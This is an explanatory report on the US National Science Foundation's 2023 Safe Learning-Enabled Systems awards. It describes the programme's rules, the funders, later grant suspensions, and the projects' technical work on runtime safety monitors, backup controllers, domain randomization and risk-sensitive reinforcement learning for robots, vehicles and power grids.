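# The first Safe Learning-Enabled Systems awards of the US National Science Foundation, fiscal year 2023

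## The programme, its rules and the eleven awards

On 31 October 2023 the US National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that funds much of the basic research at American universities, announced $10.9 million for eleven projects on the safety of systems that contain machine learning. The money came through a new programme, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (SLES), which NSF ran with two private funders, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. A learning-enabled system is one in which at least one component learned its behaviour from data, such as a chatbot or a car that uses a neural network for vision. The projects involve fifteen universities, and most of the work concerns machines that move or control something physical.

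NSF funded over $800 million of AI-related activity in fiscal year 2023, including about 500 new projects, according to GovCIO Media's *NSF Funded 500 New AI Programs in 2023 With More to Come*. The SLES awards come to less than 1.4 per cent of that figure. At the GovAI Summit in Arlington, Virginia, which the same outlet covered, NSF division director Michael Littman explained the programme's aim by comparing software with civil engineering, where people have learned from a long history of failed projects how to make the next one safe. In Littman's view, this culture of learning from failure "hasn't made it all the way into software", and software that learns must also stay safe while it changes.

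### Why a good test score does not show that a system is safe

Developers usually judge a trained model by its accuracy, the share of correct answers it gives on a test set, a fixed collection of examples kept out of the training data. Accuracy is an average, and safety often depends on rare cases. If a pedestrian detector makes no mistakes on 10,000 independent test images, its true error rate could still be about 3 in 10,000, because the 95 per cent upper confidence limit after zero failures in *n* trials is roughly 3/*n*. A car that runs the detector ten times a second makes 36,000 detections an hour, so that error rate would mean about eleven mistakes an hour. Most of them might be harmless, but the test score alone can't establish that.

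That calculation also assumes that road conditions resemble the test set, which they often do not. A distribution shift is a difference between the training data and the data a model receives in use, and an out-of-distribution input is one of a kind that the training data did not contain. Models tend to handle such inputs badly without any outward sign. *Foundations of Safety-Aware Learning in the Wild* (Li and Zhu, 2025) gives the example of a model trained on driving data that labels an unknown object a billboard, with 95 per cent confidence, and treats the route past it as safe.

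Reinforcement learning makes the problem harder. The system learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, and this produces a policy, which is a rule for choosing the next action and is often a neural network. A reward for speed does not account for pedestrian safety unless someone builds that in, and the system may have to do something dangerous before it learns not to. The policy's actions also determine its next inputs, so a small steering error can take a car into situations that were absent from its training.

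Engineers have several ways to get stronger evidence than a test score, and all of them start from a safety specification, a precise statement of what the system must always or never do, such as "The arm never moves while a person is within half a metre." Formal verification means proving mathematically that the system meets the specification for every input or condition in a defined set. The proof doesn't cover anything outside that set, and the computation can become impractical for large neural networks. Testing means running the system on chosen cases, perhaps after searching for the worst ones. One failure shows that the system is unsafe, but passing any number of tests doesn't prove that it is safe. A runtime monitor checks the system while it operates after deployment, and warns or intervenes when safety is at risk. It helps only if it detects the danger early enough and has something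 safe to fall back on.

The appropriate choice among these depends partly on what the designers could have foreseen. In an interview with Mallon (2023), published as *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants*, Nikolai Matni of the University of Pennsylvania, who leads one of the eleven projects, distinguishes "known unknowns" from "unknown unknowns". Designers can prepare for a known unknown, such as uneven ground, by varying the training environment or by training against the worst case they expect. An unknown unknown appears only once the system is in use, and the system then has to detect that it is outside its experience and weigh caution against the value of learning more.

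### Solicitation NSF 23-562

NSF published its call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), on 27 February 2023. It started from the weakness of fixed test sets, but also wrote that verifying the learned components for all possible inputs "may be difficult, if not impossible". NSF expected that researchers would often have to establish safety on systematically generated data from realistic but suitably pessimistic conditions. It also invited work on interpreting the internal logic of trained models, to find unexpected behaviour that testing from the outside would miss.

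NSF planned to spend $20 million over fiscal years 2023 and 2024, on about nine awards a year. Proposals for the first year were due on 26 May 2023. There were two sizes of award. A Foundation project could receive up to $800,000 over at most three years, and a Synergy project between $800,001 and $1.5 million over at most four. NSF planned to make up to five Foundation and four Synergy awards at each deadline. At their maximum sizes, these would total $10 million, the amount planned for each year.

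The first round exceeded that plan by two projects and $0.9 million. If each project kept within the limit for its class, at least three of the eleven should be Synergy projects. Eight Foundation and three Synergy projects, all at their ceilings, would cost $10.9 million, which is the round's total, and eleven projects with nine or more in the Foundation class would cost less than that.

Every proposal had to contain four labelled parts, and NSF returned without review any proposal that lacked one:

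- Under "Components", applicants described the parts of the system, including those that learn, and why they suited it.
- Under "Rationale", they stated in plain language what safety meant for the whole system, and why it mattered there.
- The "Safety Plan" set out the assumptions about the environment under which the system would be safe, and a technique, at least partly automated or interactive, for establishing how far the safety properties held.
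- Under "Validation", applicants explained how they would check the claimed guarantees through simulation, prototypes and work with actual systems, which could be small-scale ones. For a Synergy project this had to include experiments on an actual learning-enabled system.

The requirement to state assumptions is probably the most useful of these to readers of the results. A guarantee that a robot never hits a shelf may hold only for floors with a certain grip, or for sensor errors below a certain size, and it means little if those limits aren't stated. NSF set a similar standard for the programme as a whole. It would count SLES a success if future developers could explain informally why their systems were safe to deploy in unpredictable environments, and then back the explanation with rigorous evidence.

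NSF would not fund proposals that applied existing machine-learning methods without attention to safety, studied learning-enabled systems without addressing safety, or sought higher accuracy on standard tasks with safety as a by-product. It also excluded research on securing learning-enabled systems against adversaries, and this exclusion had the largest consequences. It ruled out, for example, defences against someone who alters a road sign to fool a car, although such an attack can cause the same crash as an accidental failure.

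The line is not sharp, because researchers also use simulated adversaries to test systems. *CRASH* (Kulkarni, Zhang and Behl, 2024) describes a system that trains opposing traffic to expose failures in a self-driving car's planning software, and a project of the same name is among the eleven awards. The hostile driver in the simulation is a tool for finding rare accidents before they happen on a road, and no attacker is involved.

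NSF accepted proposals only from US universities and colleges and from non-profit research organisations, so companies could not apply. Each investigator could submit one proposal per deadline.

### Who paid and who decided

Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $5 million to NSF for the programme, a quarter of the planned $20 million. Open Philanthropy is a grant-making organisation that advises Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. NSF would use the money to fund foundational research on ways "to guarantee the safety of machine learning systems". Open Philanthropy placed the grant in its focus area of potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence.

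NSF had a different starting point, and emphasised health care, criminal justice, finance and autonomous machines. The solicitation accommodates both. The failures it covers include system crashes, prediction errors and systems "competently achieving unintended objectives", which has long worried people who study advanced AI. The first round leaned towards autonomous machines. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop for SLES investigators and other researchers, describes the safety of autonomous systems for control and robotics as the catalyst for the programme. Judging by NSF's summaries of the eleven projects, only Harvard's and the one UCLA shares with Illinois centre on generative models.

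NSF ran the peer review and made the award decisions. The private funders, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, observed the process but had no vote. They could see the proposals, reviews without the reviewers' names, and summaries of the panels' discussions. Their employees could not take part in any proposal, even as unpaid collaborators. NSF shares information from the funded projects' annual and final reports with both funders.

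Award holders must acknowledge NSF and its partners in publications about work done under an award, and NSF's model wording includes the grant number. Readers can use this to distinguish papers produced under an award from other papers by the same researchers.

### The eleven projects

NSF's announcement lists the projects' titles and universities with short summaries, but omits their investigators, award numbers and individual amounts. The universities have published some of these details. At Pennsylvania, Matni and George Pappas hold a Foundation award, and Rajeev Alur leads a Synergy project. Mallon reported that Alur's team started work in October 2023. Ming Jin of Virginia Tech works with Javad Lavaei of Berkeley on power systems, according to the Sanghani Center's *News featuring Ming Jin*. Tucker wrote for the Illinois engineering school that Naira Hovakimyan leads the project Illinois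 shares with South Carolina.

Two universities state their share of a project's funding. Arizona State University's *Safe Distributional-Reinforcement-Learning-Enabled Systems* puts the university's share of a three-university project at $750,000 over four years, a term that only the Synergy class allowed. Augusta University's *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems* gives a share of $270,913 over three years, which fits either class.

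For four projects, the best evidence of who was involved is the programme of the 2025 investigators' meeting, ASSET Center's *NSF Workshop on the Science of Safe AI*. It lists Madhur Behl, Weiming Xiang and Xian Yu as SLES principal investigators, with talks that have the same titles as their projects. It also lists talks by Dung Hoang Tran and Cho-Jui Hsieh that closely match a project's subject, so the table marks their names as probable. A dash marks a detail that none of these sources confirms.

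| Project | Universities | Investigators | Class | Amount and dates | Source for details |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundations of Safety-Aware Learning in the Wild | Wisconsin–Madison | Sharon Li (lead), Jerry Zhu | — | — | Li and Zhu |
| Vision-Based Maximally-Symbolic Safety Supervisor with Graceful Degradation and Procedural Validation | Princeton | — | — | — | — |
| Safety under Distributional Shift in Learning-Enabled Power Systems | Virginia Tech; UC Berkeley | Ming Jin; Javad Lavaei | — | — | Sanghani Center |
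| Safe Distributional-Reinforcement Learning-Enabled Systems | Michigan; Arizona State; Ohio State | Xian Yu; lead — | Synergy (from its length) | Arizona State share: $750,000, 1 October 2023 to 30 September 2027 | Arizona State University; ASSET Center |
| Specification-guided Perception-enabled Conformal Safe Reinforcement Learning | Pennsylvania | Rajeev Alur (lead), Osbert Bastani, Dinesh Jayaraman, Eric Wong | Synergy | Work began October 2023; amount — | Mallon |
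| A Theoretical Lens on Generative AI Safety | Harvard | — | — | — | — |
| Guaranteed Tubes for Safe Learning across Autonomy Architectures | Illinois Urbana-Champaign; South Carolina | Naira Hovakimyan (lead), Shenlong Wang; Xiaofeng Wang | — | — | Tucker |
| Bridging offline design and online adaptation in safe learning-enabled systems | Pennsylvania; UC Berkeley | Nikolai Matni (lead), George Pappas; Berkeley — | Foundation | — | Mallon |
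| CRASH (stress tests for self-driving software) | Virginia | Madhur Behl | — | — | ASSET Center |
| Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems | Nebraska–Lincoln; Augusta | Weiming Xiang; Dung Hoang Tran (probable) | — | Augusta share: $270,913, 1 December 2023 to 30 November 2026 | Augusta University; ASSET Center |
| Verifying and Enforcing Safety Constraints in AI-based Sequential Generation | UCLA; Illinois Urbana-Champaign | Cho-Jui Hsieh (probable) | — | — | ASSET Center |

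The eleven projects should have more than eleven records in NSF's award database, because universities that work together can submit linked proposals, each with its own budget, and NSF then makes a separate award to each university. The titles of such awards start with "Collaborative Research", as Arizona State's and Augusta's do. *DeSimplex* (Hovakimyan, Wang and Wang, 2025) names a principal investigator at each of its two universities, which suggests another pair of awards. The table lists eighteen university entries, with Berkeley, Illinois and Pennsylvania each appearing twice, so there could be as many as eighteen records. The two confirmed shares add up to $1,020,913, or about 9 per cent of the $10.9 million. How NSF divided the other $9.9 million is not confirmed.

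NSF publicised the awards a month after the US government's fiscal year 2023 ended on 30 September 2023. They are still labelled fiscal year 2023 because the label refers to the budget that the money comes from. Proposals were due on 26 May, and NSF aims to decide within six months of a deadline, so its target was late November. But Arizona State's award began on 1 October and Alur's team started work that month, so NSF had probably settled at least some of the awards before the fiscal year closed.

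### The programme and its awards since 2023

A second round had a deadline of 16 January 2024. One of its awards gave the University of New Hampshire $1,499,417, just short of the Synergy ceiling, for *Learning Safe Policy from Human Demonstrations to Support Robot-Assisted Aging-in-Place*, which began on 30 August 2024. Another SLES award outside the first eleven supports *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches* (Malikopoulos and Vamvoudakis, 2025), which tests its methods with robotic cars in a scaled-down city. NSF had planned no third round. It has since archived both the solicitation and the *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* programme page, which has no link to a successor.

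The first awards are reaching their end dates. Augusta's ended on 30 November 2026 unless NSF extended it, and the programme's rules require a final report and a public summary of outcomes within 120 days, by 30 March 2027. The Nebraska half of that project may have a different timetable. FindGrants, a commercial listing of grants, shows the same abstract with an end date of 31 July 2027 and a value of up to $400,000. A second record can appear when an investigator changes universities and takes the award with them, but the listing names no institution, so a move from Nebraska to Florida is unconfirmed.

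Federal actions against particular universities are a larger uncertainty. In May 2025 NSF terminated nearly 200 grants at Harvard, according to the American Educational Research Association's *NSF Continues Grant Terminations* (2025). On 3 September 2025 a federal court held that several agencies had unlawfully frozen and terminated over $2 billion in grants to Harvard, according to Global Freedom of Expression's *President and Fellows of Harvard College v. the Department of Health* (2025). The government appealed, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Appendix* (2026) for the appeal includes NSF's letter to Harvard of 12 May 2025 among the disputed decisions. Terminations on this scale could easily have included the Harvard SLES award, but no source confirms that they did.

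UCLA's case is similar. In letters of 30 July and 1 August 2025, NSF suspended a list of UCLA awards over alleged discrimination in admissions, antisemitism on campus and the university's policies on women's sports and women-only spaces. None of these reasons concerned the research. NSF (2025) argued in court that a suspension withholds money temporarily and can end once the university takes corrective action. In *NSF Grant Suspensions at UCLA total $90M lost in value*, Shan (2025) counted 280 active grants among the suspensions, 65 of them from the computing directorate that ran SLES. Shan breaks the grants down by field and programme and does not name the SLES award. If NSF suspended it, the interruption was probably temporary, since UCLA Faculty Association's *Suspended Grants per Total FTE by Department* (2025) records that the university's NSF grants were later restored.

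In April 2026, NSF suspended 18 grants at Berkeley, a partner in two of the eleven projects, saying that researchers had not sufficiently disclosed foreign funding. The researchers deny having received any. *New Grant Disruptions at NSF* (Ross, 2026) describes the grants as spread across many topics and directorates, and does not single out either SLES project. According to Newsday, NSF mentioned money from China in only one of the suspensions and named countries such as France, Germany and Japan in the others.

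Ross also explains that public grant records do not show suspensions, even indefinite ones, because a suspension is not a final action. NSF had not updated its list of terminated grants since June 2025. An SLES award could therefore look active in public records while its team had no access to the money.

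## Safety monitors and backup controllers for robots, vehicles and power grids

Four of the eleven projects concern machines that must operate safely in conditions their designers could only partly predict. DeSimplex (Illinois and South Carolina) and Princeton's supervisor both let a trusted component overrule a learned one. The Penn and Berkeley project tries to learn from what the designers did not foresee. The Virginia Tech and Berkeley project is mainly about power grids.

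### From Simplex to DeSimplex

The Simplex architecture lets engineers run a controller they don't fully trust by pairing it with one they do. A high-performance controller runs the machine, with a simple safe controller as backup, which may do little more than stop the machine. A monitor switches control between them. The architecture was 20 years old when *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) appeared. Its original purpose, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), was to test new and complicated controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software while it was running.

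Some fighter jets have carried a system built on a similar principle since 2014, with the pilot as the main controller. In May 2016, the system detected that a jet was about to hit the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up. The jet recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

DeSimplex, short for Data-Enabled Simplex, applies the idea to cars and drones that learn. The main controller and the backup each have their own perception, planning and control. The main controller takes data from every sensor and uses unverified learned components. The backup takes data only from sensors that the team considers reliable, and it plans for the worst case. A safety monitor estimates how far the learned components can be trusted at a given moment. While the backup has control, the learned components continue to collect data and train. Hovakimyan and colleagues intend this to give the components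 time to recover.

### The safety tube and the switching rule

The rule for switching to the backup depends on a safety tube that the team computes in advance. The tube is, in effect, the set of situations along the vehicle's path from which the backup can still avoid a collision. The team computes it with stochastic reachability analysis, which works out where a system could end up, and with what probability, given its starting point and the disturbances acting on it. The backup takes control when the vehicle and a nearby obstacle approach the tube's boundary, because beyond it the backup would no longer be guaranteed to avoid a collision.

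Suppose a car is approaching a stationary obstacle at 10 m/s, and its backup controller can brake at 5 m/s². Stopping takes *v*²/2*a*, or 10 m. If switching to the backup takes 0.2 seconds, the car covers another 2 m before it starts to slow. If its position estimate could be wrong by 1 m, the backup needs 1 m more, so the switch must begin at least 13 m from the obstacle. (A full calculation would also allow for the car speeding up during the delay.) At 20 m/s, the distance rises to 40 + 4 + 1 = 45 m. As long as the car is farther away than the switching distance for its speed, the learned controller needs no verification, because the backup can still stop the car.

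The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the numbers used to compute it. Suppose that rain halves the available braking to 2.5 m/s² but the tube is still computed for a dry road. The backup takes over at 13 m as planned, 10 m remain after the delay and the position error, and the car hits the obstacle at about 7 m/s. If instead the brakes work but the position estimate is wrong by 3 m rather than 1 m, the car has 8 m in which to brake and hits the obstacle at about 4.5 m/s. The backup's sensors must also detect the obstacle, and a fault that affects both sides at once would defeat the arrangement.

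Other researchers express the condition on the backup as a region of attraction, the set of states from which the backup provably returns the system to stable operation. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) bases its switching condition on this region because the main controller may destabilise the machine.

### What the DeSimplex team has published since February 2025

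Hovakimyan and colleagues listed nine papers in their slides for the February 2025 investigators' meeting. Seven were already out or accepted, on subjects such as flying quadrotors in strong wind and overconfidence in 3D mapping. Judging by their titles, none of the seven dealt with the switch. The central paper, on guaranteed safety through safety tubes, was still in preparation and does not appear to have come out since. The team's newer papers address how far a vehicle can stray from its predicted motion and how wrong its position estimate can be, both of which are needed for a safety tube.

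For the first of these, the slides name a method called DRAC as part of the backup's control. *L1-DRAC* (Gahlawat, Karumanchi and Hovakimyan, 2025) builds it on L1 adaptive control, which engineers have already used on a subscale NASA aircraft and a Learjet. The controller runs a model of the vehicle alongside the real one and compares the predicted state with the measured state at very short intervals. It treats the difference as an estimate of the unknown forces, smooths that estimate, and subtracts it from the next command. This bounds the gap between two probability distributions, one for the vehicle's position in the model and one for its actual position. The gap is a Wasserstein distance, roughly the average distance probability would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

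*Distributionally Robust Planning with L1 Adaptive Control* (Hakobyan, Nazarians and colleagues, 2026) combines this controller with a planner. The method adds the bound on the vehicle's motion to a similar bound for the obstacles, estimated from sensor samples. The planner then chooses a path on which the probability of collision stays below a set limit for every distribution within the combined bound.

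The researchers tested the method on a simulated robot among moving obstacles, with 100 runs on each of four paths and a limit of 5 per cent. A run failed if the robot collided, the planner found no acceptable path, or the computation broke down numerically.

| Path | Failures without the adaptive controller | Failures with it |
|---|---|---|
| Figure-eight | 24% | 0% |
| Circle | 86% | 0% |
| Lissajous curve | 8% | 0% |
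| Spiral | 44% | 1% |

Hakobyan and colleagues' table shows one failure on the spiral path, although they write that the method eliminated failures on all four paths. The improvement is large either way. The experiment is weaker support for the guarantee, because the team started from the certified distances and then tuned them for performance, so the theorem may not cover the values used in the simulation.

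The theorem applies only at the instants when the planner updates, and only while the planner can find an acceptable path. The 5 per cent limit applies separately at each instant, so the risk over a whole journey could be much higher. The theorem also assumes that obstacles do not react to the robot, but most human drivers on a road would.

The second quantity is the position error, which was 1 m in the braking example. A real vehicle has to estimate it, and *MUSE* (Kim, Che and colleagues, 2026) trains a neural network to do so for drones that navigate by camera and motion sensors. The network takes a sequence of recent images, motion readings and position estimates, and outputs a correction and a measure of the remaining uncertainty. On a public set of drone flights, it cut the error of one navigation system from 0.164 m to 0.089 m and left the errors of three other systems, which were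 already more accurate, almost unchanged.

The uncertainty estimates matter more for safety. For one of those systems, the built-in estimates differed from the actual errors by about 90 per cent on average, and MUSE reduced this to 14 per cent. On the team's own, harder flights, the difference was still about 40 per cent, although the rival method did worse. These figures also describe typical errors, whereas a tube needs a limit that the error almost never exceeds. Kim and colleagues leave the connection to planning and control for future work.

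Both 2026 papers acknowledge NSF grant 2331878 among other funding, and *MUSE* also acknowledges 2331879. These numbers immediately precede 2331880, which the Penn team identifies as its SLES award, so they are probably the two grants for DeSimplex. Tucker reported that the team hoped to experiment with electric cars and quadrotors by the project's third year. The *MUSE* flights used a real drone, but they tested position estimates. A published test of the complete architecture, with a real vehicle switching from one side to the other, would be much stronger evidence than any of this.

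### The cost of a cautious backup

One objection to all such designs is that the backup will take over when it isn't needed. In the braking example, to be safe on wet roads, an engineer would plan for a deceleration of 2.5 m/s² and move the takeover point from 13 m to 23 m. But a learned controller making an ordinary stop at a queue of traffic might not start to brake gently until 20 m. The backup would therefore interrupt every such stop, even on dry days, and the learned controller would rarely finish a manoeuvre.

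Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, who are not part of the project, identify the same weakness, that the main controller's freedom depends on how large a safe region engineers can certify for the backup. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), they propose keeping several backups with different safe regions. They report that their system stayed safe when they injected faults, in tests that included a physical robot.

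The DeSimplex team's answer to this objection is to build a more capable backup. A backup that can steer around an obstacle or adapt to a slippery road has a larger safe region than one that can only brake, so it can take over later. Gahlawat and colleagues add that worst-case analysis also adds excess caution, and that reasoning about probabilities allows tighter margins. I found no measurement from the team of how often its backup would take over in normal driving, which would be the most useful evidence for settling the objection.

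### Penn and Berkeley: learning from what the designers missed

Nikolai Matni and George Pappas's project is based on the distinction between known and unknown unknowns. GRASP Lab's *Bridging Offline Design and Online Adaptation in Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* describes a repeating cycle of two phases. In the offline phase, engineers design a system that provably withstands the known unknowns. In the online phase, a monitor checks for conditions the design did not cover, and the system adapts to them where it can. The data are then used in the next round of design.

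Some of those data are more useful than others. Matni told Mallon that a four-legged robot learns little from walking on flat ground and much more from slipping once on a patch of oil. The project aims to develop a quantitative theory of which data are "safety-rich", and the team planned to test its methods on a four-legged robot in a search-and-rescue scenario.

End-to-end safety has an unusual meaning here, because the guarantee covers the repeated process of design and deployment, and an individual robot might still fail. Matni said, "I'm okay with losing a few robots", if the process eventually produces one that succeeds. That seems reasonable for search and rescue with cheap machines, but much less so for cars with people in them.

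The project's main published result concerns the offline phase. Engineers often train a robot's controller in simulation, and the simulation never matches reality exactly. A popular remedy is domain randomization, which means training one controller on many plausible versions of the system, for example with different weights or amounts of friction. It often works, but nobody had a good theory of how widely to vary the versions or how much the variation reduces the controller's performance.

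Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, studied domain randomization in the simplest standard setting. The system's next state is a linear function of its current state and the control input, plus random noise, and the engineer doesn't know the coefficients. Controllers are judged by the long-run average of the squared state and the squared input, so a good one keeps the system near zero using small inputs. The engineer runs *N* experiments with random inputs, estimates the coefficients, and designs a controller. The researchers studied how far this controller's average exceeds that of the best possible controller.

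They compared three ways to do the design:

- Certainty equivalence treats the estimate as if it were exactly right.
- Robust control considers every system that is consistent with the data, and minimises the worst shortfall among them.
- Domain randomization minimises the average cost over the same set of systems.

An example from the paper shows the danger of the first approach. A system multiplies its state by 1.05 at each step, so any deviation grows. An engineer estimates the multiplier as 1.01 and designs a controller that subtracts 0.0424 times the state at each step. With this controller, the real system multiplies its state by about 1.008, so the deviation still grows without limit. If the engineer had designed for a multiplier of 1.10, the controller would have subtracted about 0.195 times the state, and the deviation would shrink by roughly 15 per cent a step. Robust control gains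 its safety this way, but it uses more control effort than the real system needs. Domain randomization offers similar protection because the average cost is infinite if the controller leaves any appreciable share of the sampled systems unstable. The method therefore has to find a controller that works for almost all of them.

The main theorem states that, once *N* is large enough, the excess cost of domain randomization is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

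40 (1 + log(2/δ)/*d*) · tr(*HF*⁻¹)/*N* + 16 log(2/δ) · ‖*HF*⁻¹‖/*N* + a term that shrinks as 1/*N*^(3/2).

Here *d* is the number of unknown coefficients, *F* measures how much an experiment reveals about them, and *H* measures how much a mistake in them raises the cost. Ten times as many experiments therefore cut the main part of the bound by a factor of ten. tr(*HF*⁻¹)/*N* adds up the harm from the remaining uncertainty in every direction, and earlier work had shown that no method can beat it by more than a constant factor. Certainty equivalence achieves the same rate. For robust control, the team also proved a rate of 1/*N*, improving on the previous best of 1/√*N*. The robust control bound has *d*‖*HF*⁻¹‖ in place of tr(*HF*⁻¹), which treats every direction as if it were as harmful as the worst one.

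The result depends on how much the versions vary. The theorem uses a uniform distribution over the set of systems that are plausible given the data, and that set shrinks as data accumulate. This fits the project's loop well, since each round of deployment could narrow the set for the next design. The paper covers a single batch of experiments, with no monitor or deployment.

In simulations of a three-dimensional linear system with 500 random seeds, robust control and domain randomization both stabilised the system with fewer experiments than certainty equivalence. With more data, domain randomization outperformed robust control and matched certainty equivalence. In pendulum simulations with 100 seeds, it also outperformed certainty equivalence when data were scarce. In these simulations, domain randomization, a compromise between the other two methods, avoided most of the performance loss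 caused by caution. This is the Penn team's best answer to the objection about cautious designs.

The theory explains only part of this. The theorem requires more data before it applies to domain randomization than to certainty equivalence, whereas the simulations suggest the opposite. Fujinami and colleagues also had no proof that their training algorithm converges, and *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2025) later studied that type of algorithm. A more practical limit is that the real system must belong to the family of systems that the engineer varies. Robots with joints, contacts and slippery feet don't belong to any linear family, and Fujinami and colleagues leave that case open.

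### Learned safety certificates

A monitor in the online phase can use a safety certificate to check whether the machine is still safe. The certificate is a function of the machine's state that is positive in safe states, and some available action can always keep it from falling below zero. For the braking car, one certificate is the distance to the obstacle minus *v*²/2*a*. Under full braking both terms shrink at the same rate, so their difference stays constant, and a car that starts with a positive value never reaches the obstacle.

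Few machines have a formula this simple. Researchers can instead train a neural network to approximate the certificate, but the network may be wrong somewhere. Claire Tomlin of Berkeley spoke on this problem at the 2025 investigators' meeting, in a talk listed as "Certified Learning of Safety Certificates". Tomlin is probably the Berkeley partner in Matni's project, but the ASSET Center programme for the meeting does not link speakers to awards, and no paper by Tomlin is confirmed as a product of the project.

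*Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (2023), a paper from outside the project, indicates what certification can mean here. It tests a learned safe set on random samples and derives an upper limit, at a chosen confidence level, on the share of the set that could be unsafe. In the simplest case the 3/*n* rule from the pedestrian detector applies, so 3,000 samples without a violation limit the unsafe share to about 0.1 per cent, though that share could still include a situation the machine encounters every day.

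*Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) describes two problems with switching to a backup controller. Designers usually pick by hand the certificate value that triggers the switch, and switching to a learned, unverified backup carries no formal guarantee. The paper sets the value from test data instead. DeSimplex avoids the second problem by requiring a verified backup.

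### Princeton's vision-based supervisor

According to NSF, Princeton's project is to develop technology that continuously monitors robots, such as self-driving cars and home robots, and intervenes when safety requires it. The rest of the design can only be inferred from the project's title, *Vision-Based Maximally-Symbolic Safety Supervisor with Graceful Degradation and Procedural Validation*. "Maximally symbolic" suggests that the supervisor reasons as far as possible with explicit objects and rules, such as "person, two metres ahead", which people can inspect. "Graceful degradation" suggests that it reduces performance in stages when its visual perception is less certain, which would be another way to avoid excessive takeovers. "Procedural validation" probably means testing on automatically generated scenes.

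Cameras make safety monitoring harder because a braking rule, for example, needs a distance and a speed, and an image gives neither directly. Most vision-based safety filters therefore depend on a perception model to estimate a few such quantities from images, as *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (2025) explains, and errors in that model carry over into the safety decision. The same study, which is separate from Princeton's project, built filters on general-purpose vision models and found that training those models further for the safety task substantially improved collision avoidance.

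The project's leaders are also unconfirmed. *Science of Safe AI* lists Jaime Fernández Fisac and Jia Deng among its participants, and *FaSTrack* (2021) identifies Fisac as director of Princeton's Safe Robotics Laboratory. Both are plausible candidates because they attended, but so did other Princeton researchers. Without a confirmed investigator or award number, it is hard to credit any particular experiment to the project.

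### Power grids when conditions change

Power grid operators must continuously match supply to demand within the limits of each line and generator. A learned controller may do this well under the conditions in its training data but later have to handle a heatwave, the sudden loss of a power station, or a neighbourhood that has installed solar panels since the data were collected. These are distribution shifts, and the worst are rare, so historical records contain few examples.

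According to NSF, Ming Jin of Virginia Tech and Javad Lavaei of Berkeley plan to design learned systems for such conditions, study how several decision-makers can cooperate, and stress-test the results on rare events. Jin's talk at the 2025 meeting was titled "Antifragility through Test-Time Adaptation". In test-time adaptation, a model adjusts itself to the data it receives in use. An antifragile system improves under stress. No paper with measured results is confirmed as a product of this award either.

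The Simplex idea is harder to apply to a power grid than to a car. A car's backup controller can usually stop the car, but a grid has to keep running, and the closest equivalent is to cut off some customers to keep power on for the rest. An unnecessary takeover could therefore leave homes or hospitals without power. This makes adaptation more attractive, but a controller that changes during use may no longer behave as it did when engineers tested it, so the stress tests would also have to cover how it adapts.

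## Safe reinforcement learning, stress testing and verification

The monitors and backup controllers described so far limit the harm a bad learned policy can do. Four other projects work on the policy itself. Two of them, one at Michigan, Arizona State and Ohio State and the other at Pennsylvania, change how a policy learns. Virginia's CRASH project searches for situations in which a driving policy fails, and a team at Nebraska and Augusta calculates how likely a system is to break a requirement.

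### Learning the whole distribution of costs

Ordinary reinforcement learning ranks policies by their average total cost, or by average reward, which is cost with the sign reversed. Suppose one policy always costs 10, and another costs 0 with probability 0.95 and 100 with probability 0.05. The second policy costs 5 on average, so ordinary reinforcement learning selects it. If a cost of 100 stands for a drone hitting someone, most people would prefer the first.

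Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost over the worst share α of outcomes. For a total cost *Z*, it equals

the minimum over *t* of *t* + E[max(*Z* − *t*, 0)]/α.

With α = 0.1, the worst tenth of the gamble's outcomes is half 100s and half 0s, so its CVaR is 50. (In the formula, the minimum is at *t* = 0, which gives 0.05 × 100/0.1.) The steady policy has a CVaR of 10, so it is now much the better of the two. With α = 1, CVaR is the average. The gamble's CVaR is 5/α for any α of 0.05 or more, so someone who looks at the worst half of outcomes would be indifferent between the two policies. Somebody has to choose α, since the formula doesn't determine it.

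The team from Michigan, Ohio State and Arizona State University has its algorithm learn the full probability distribution of the cost instead of estimating CVaR directly for one α. Engineers can then use the distribution to calculate CVaR for any α, or a different measure of risk.

The algorithm in *On the Approximation and Convergence of Distributional Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Yu, Xiao and Ying, 2024) stores the distribution of total future cost as probabilities on *N* evenly spaced costs, with a separate distribution for every action in every situation. The total is the immediate cost plus the discounted cost from the next situation onwards, so the algorithm takes the next situation's distribution, multiplies its costs by the discount factor and adds the immediate cost. If a result falls between two of the *N* values, the algorithm splits the probability between them. The distributions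 settle after enough repetitions.

The algorithm then works out how a small change in the policy's parameters would change the probability *p*ᵢ of each cost *z*ᵢ. The gradient of CVaR is

(1/α) · Σ (*z*ᵢ − *q*) ∇*p*ᵢ, summed over the costs above *q*,

where *q* is the cost at which the worst share α begins. Costs below *q* drop out, so the update responds only to the bad outcomes. The policy takes a small step in the direction that lowers CVaR, and the cycle starts again.

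Yu and colleagues prove that this process reaches a point where the gradient is close to zero, in a number of steps that grows in proportion to 1/ε for a tolerance ε. They don't prove that the resulting policy is the best one, and they consider a stationary point the best achievable guarantee because the problem is highly non-convex. This limitation matters because the policies in their tests use a softmax, a function that turns scores into probabilities, and its gradient also approaches zero when one action in each state has a probability close to 1. A policy that is almost certain to take a dangerous route could therefore have a gradient small enough to satisfy the theorem.

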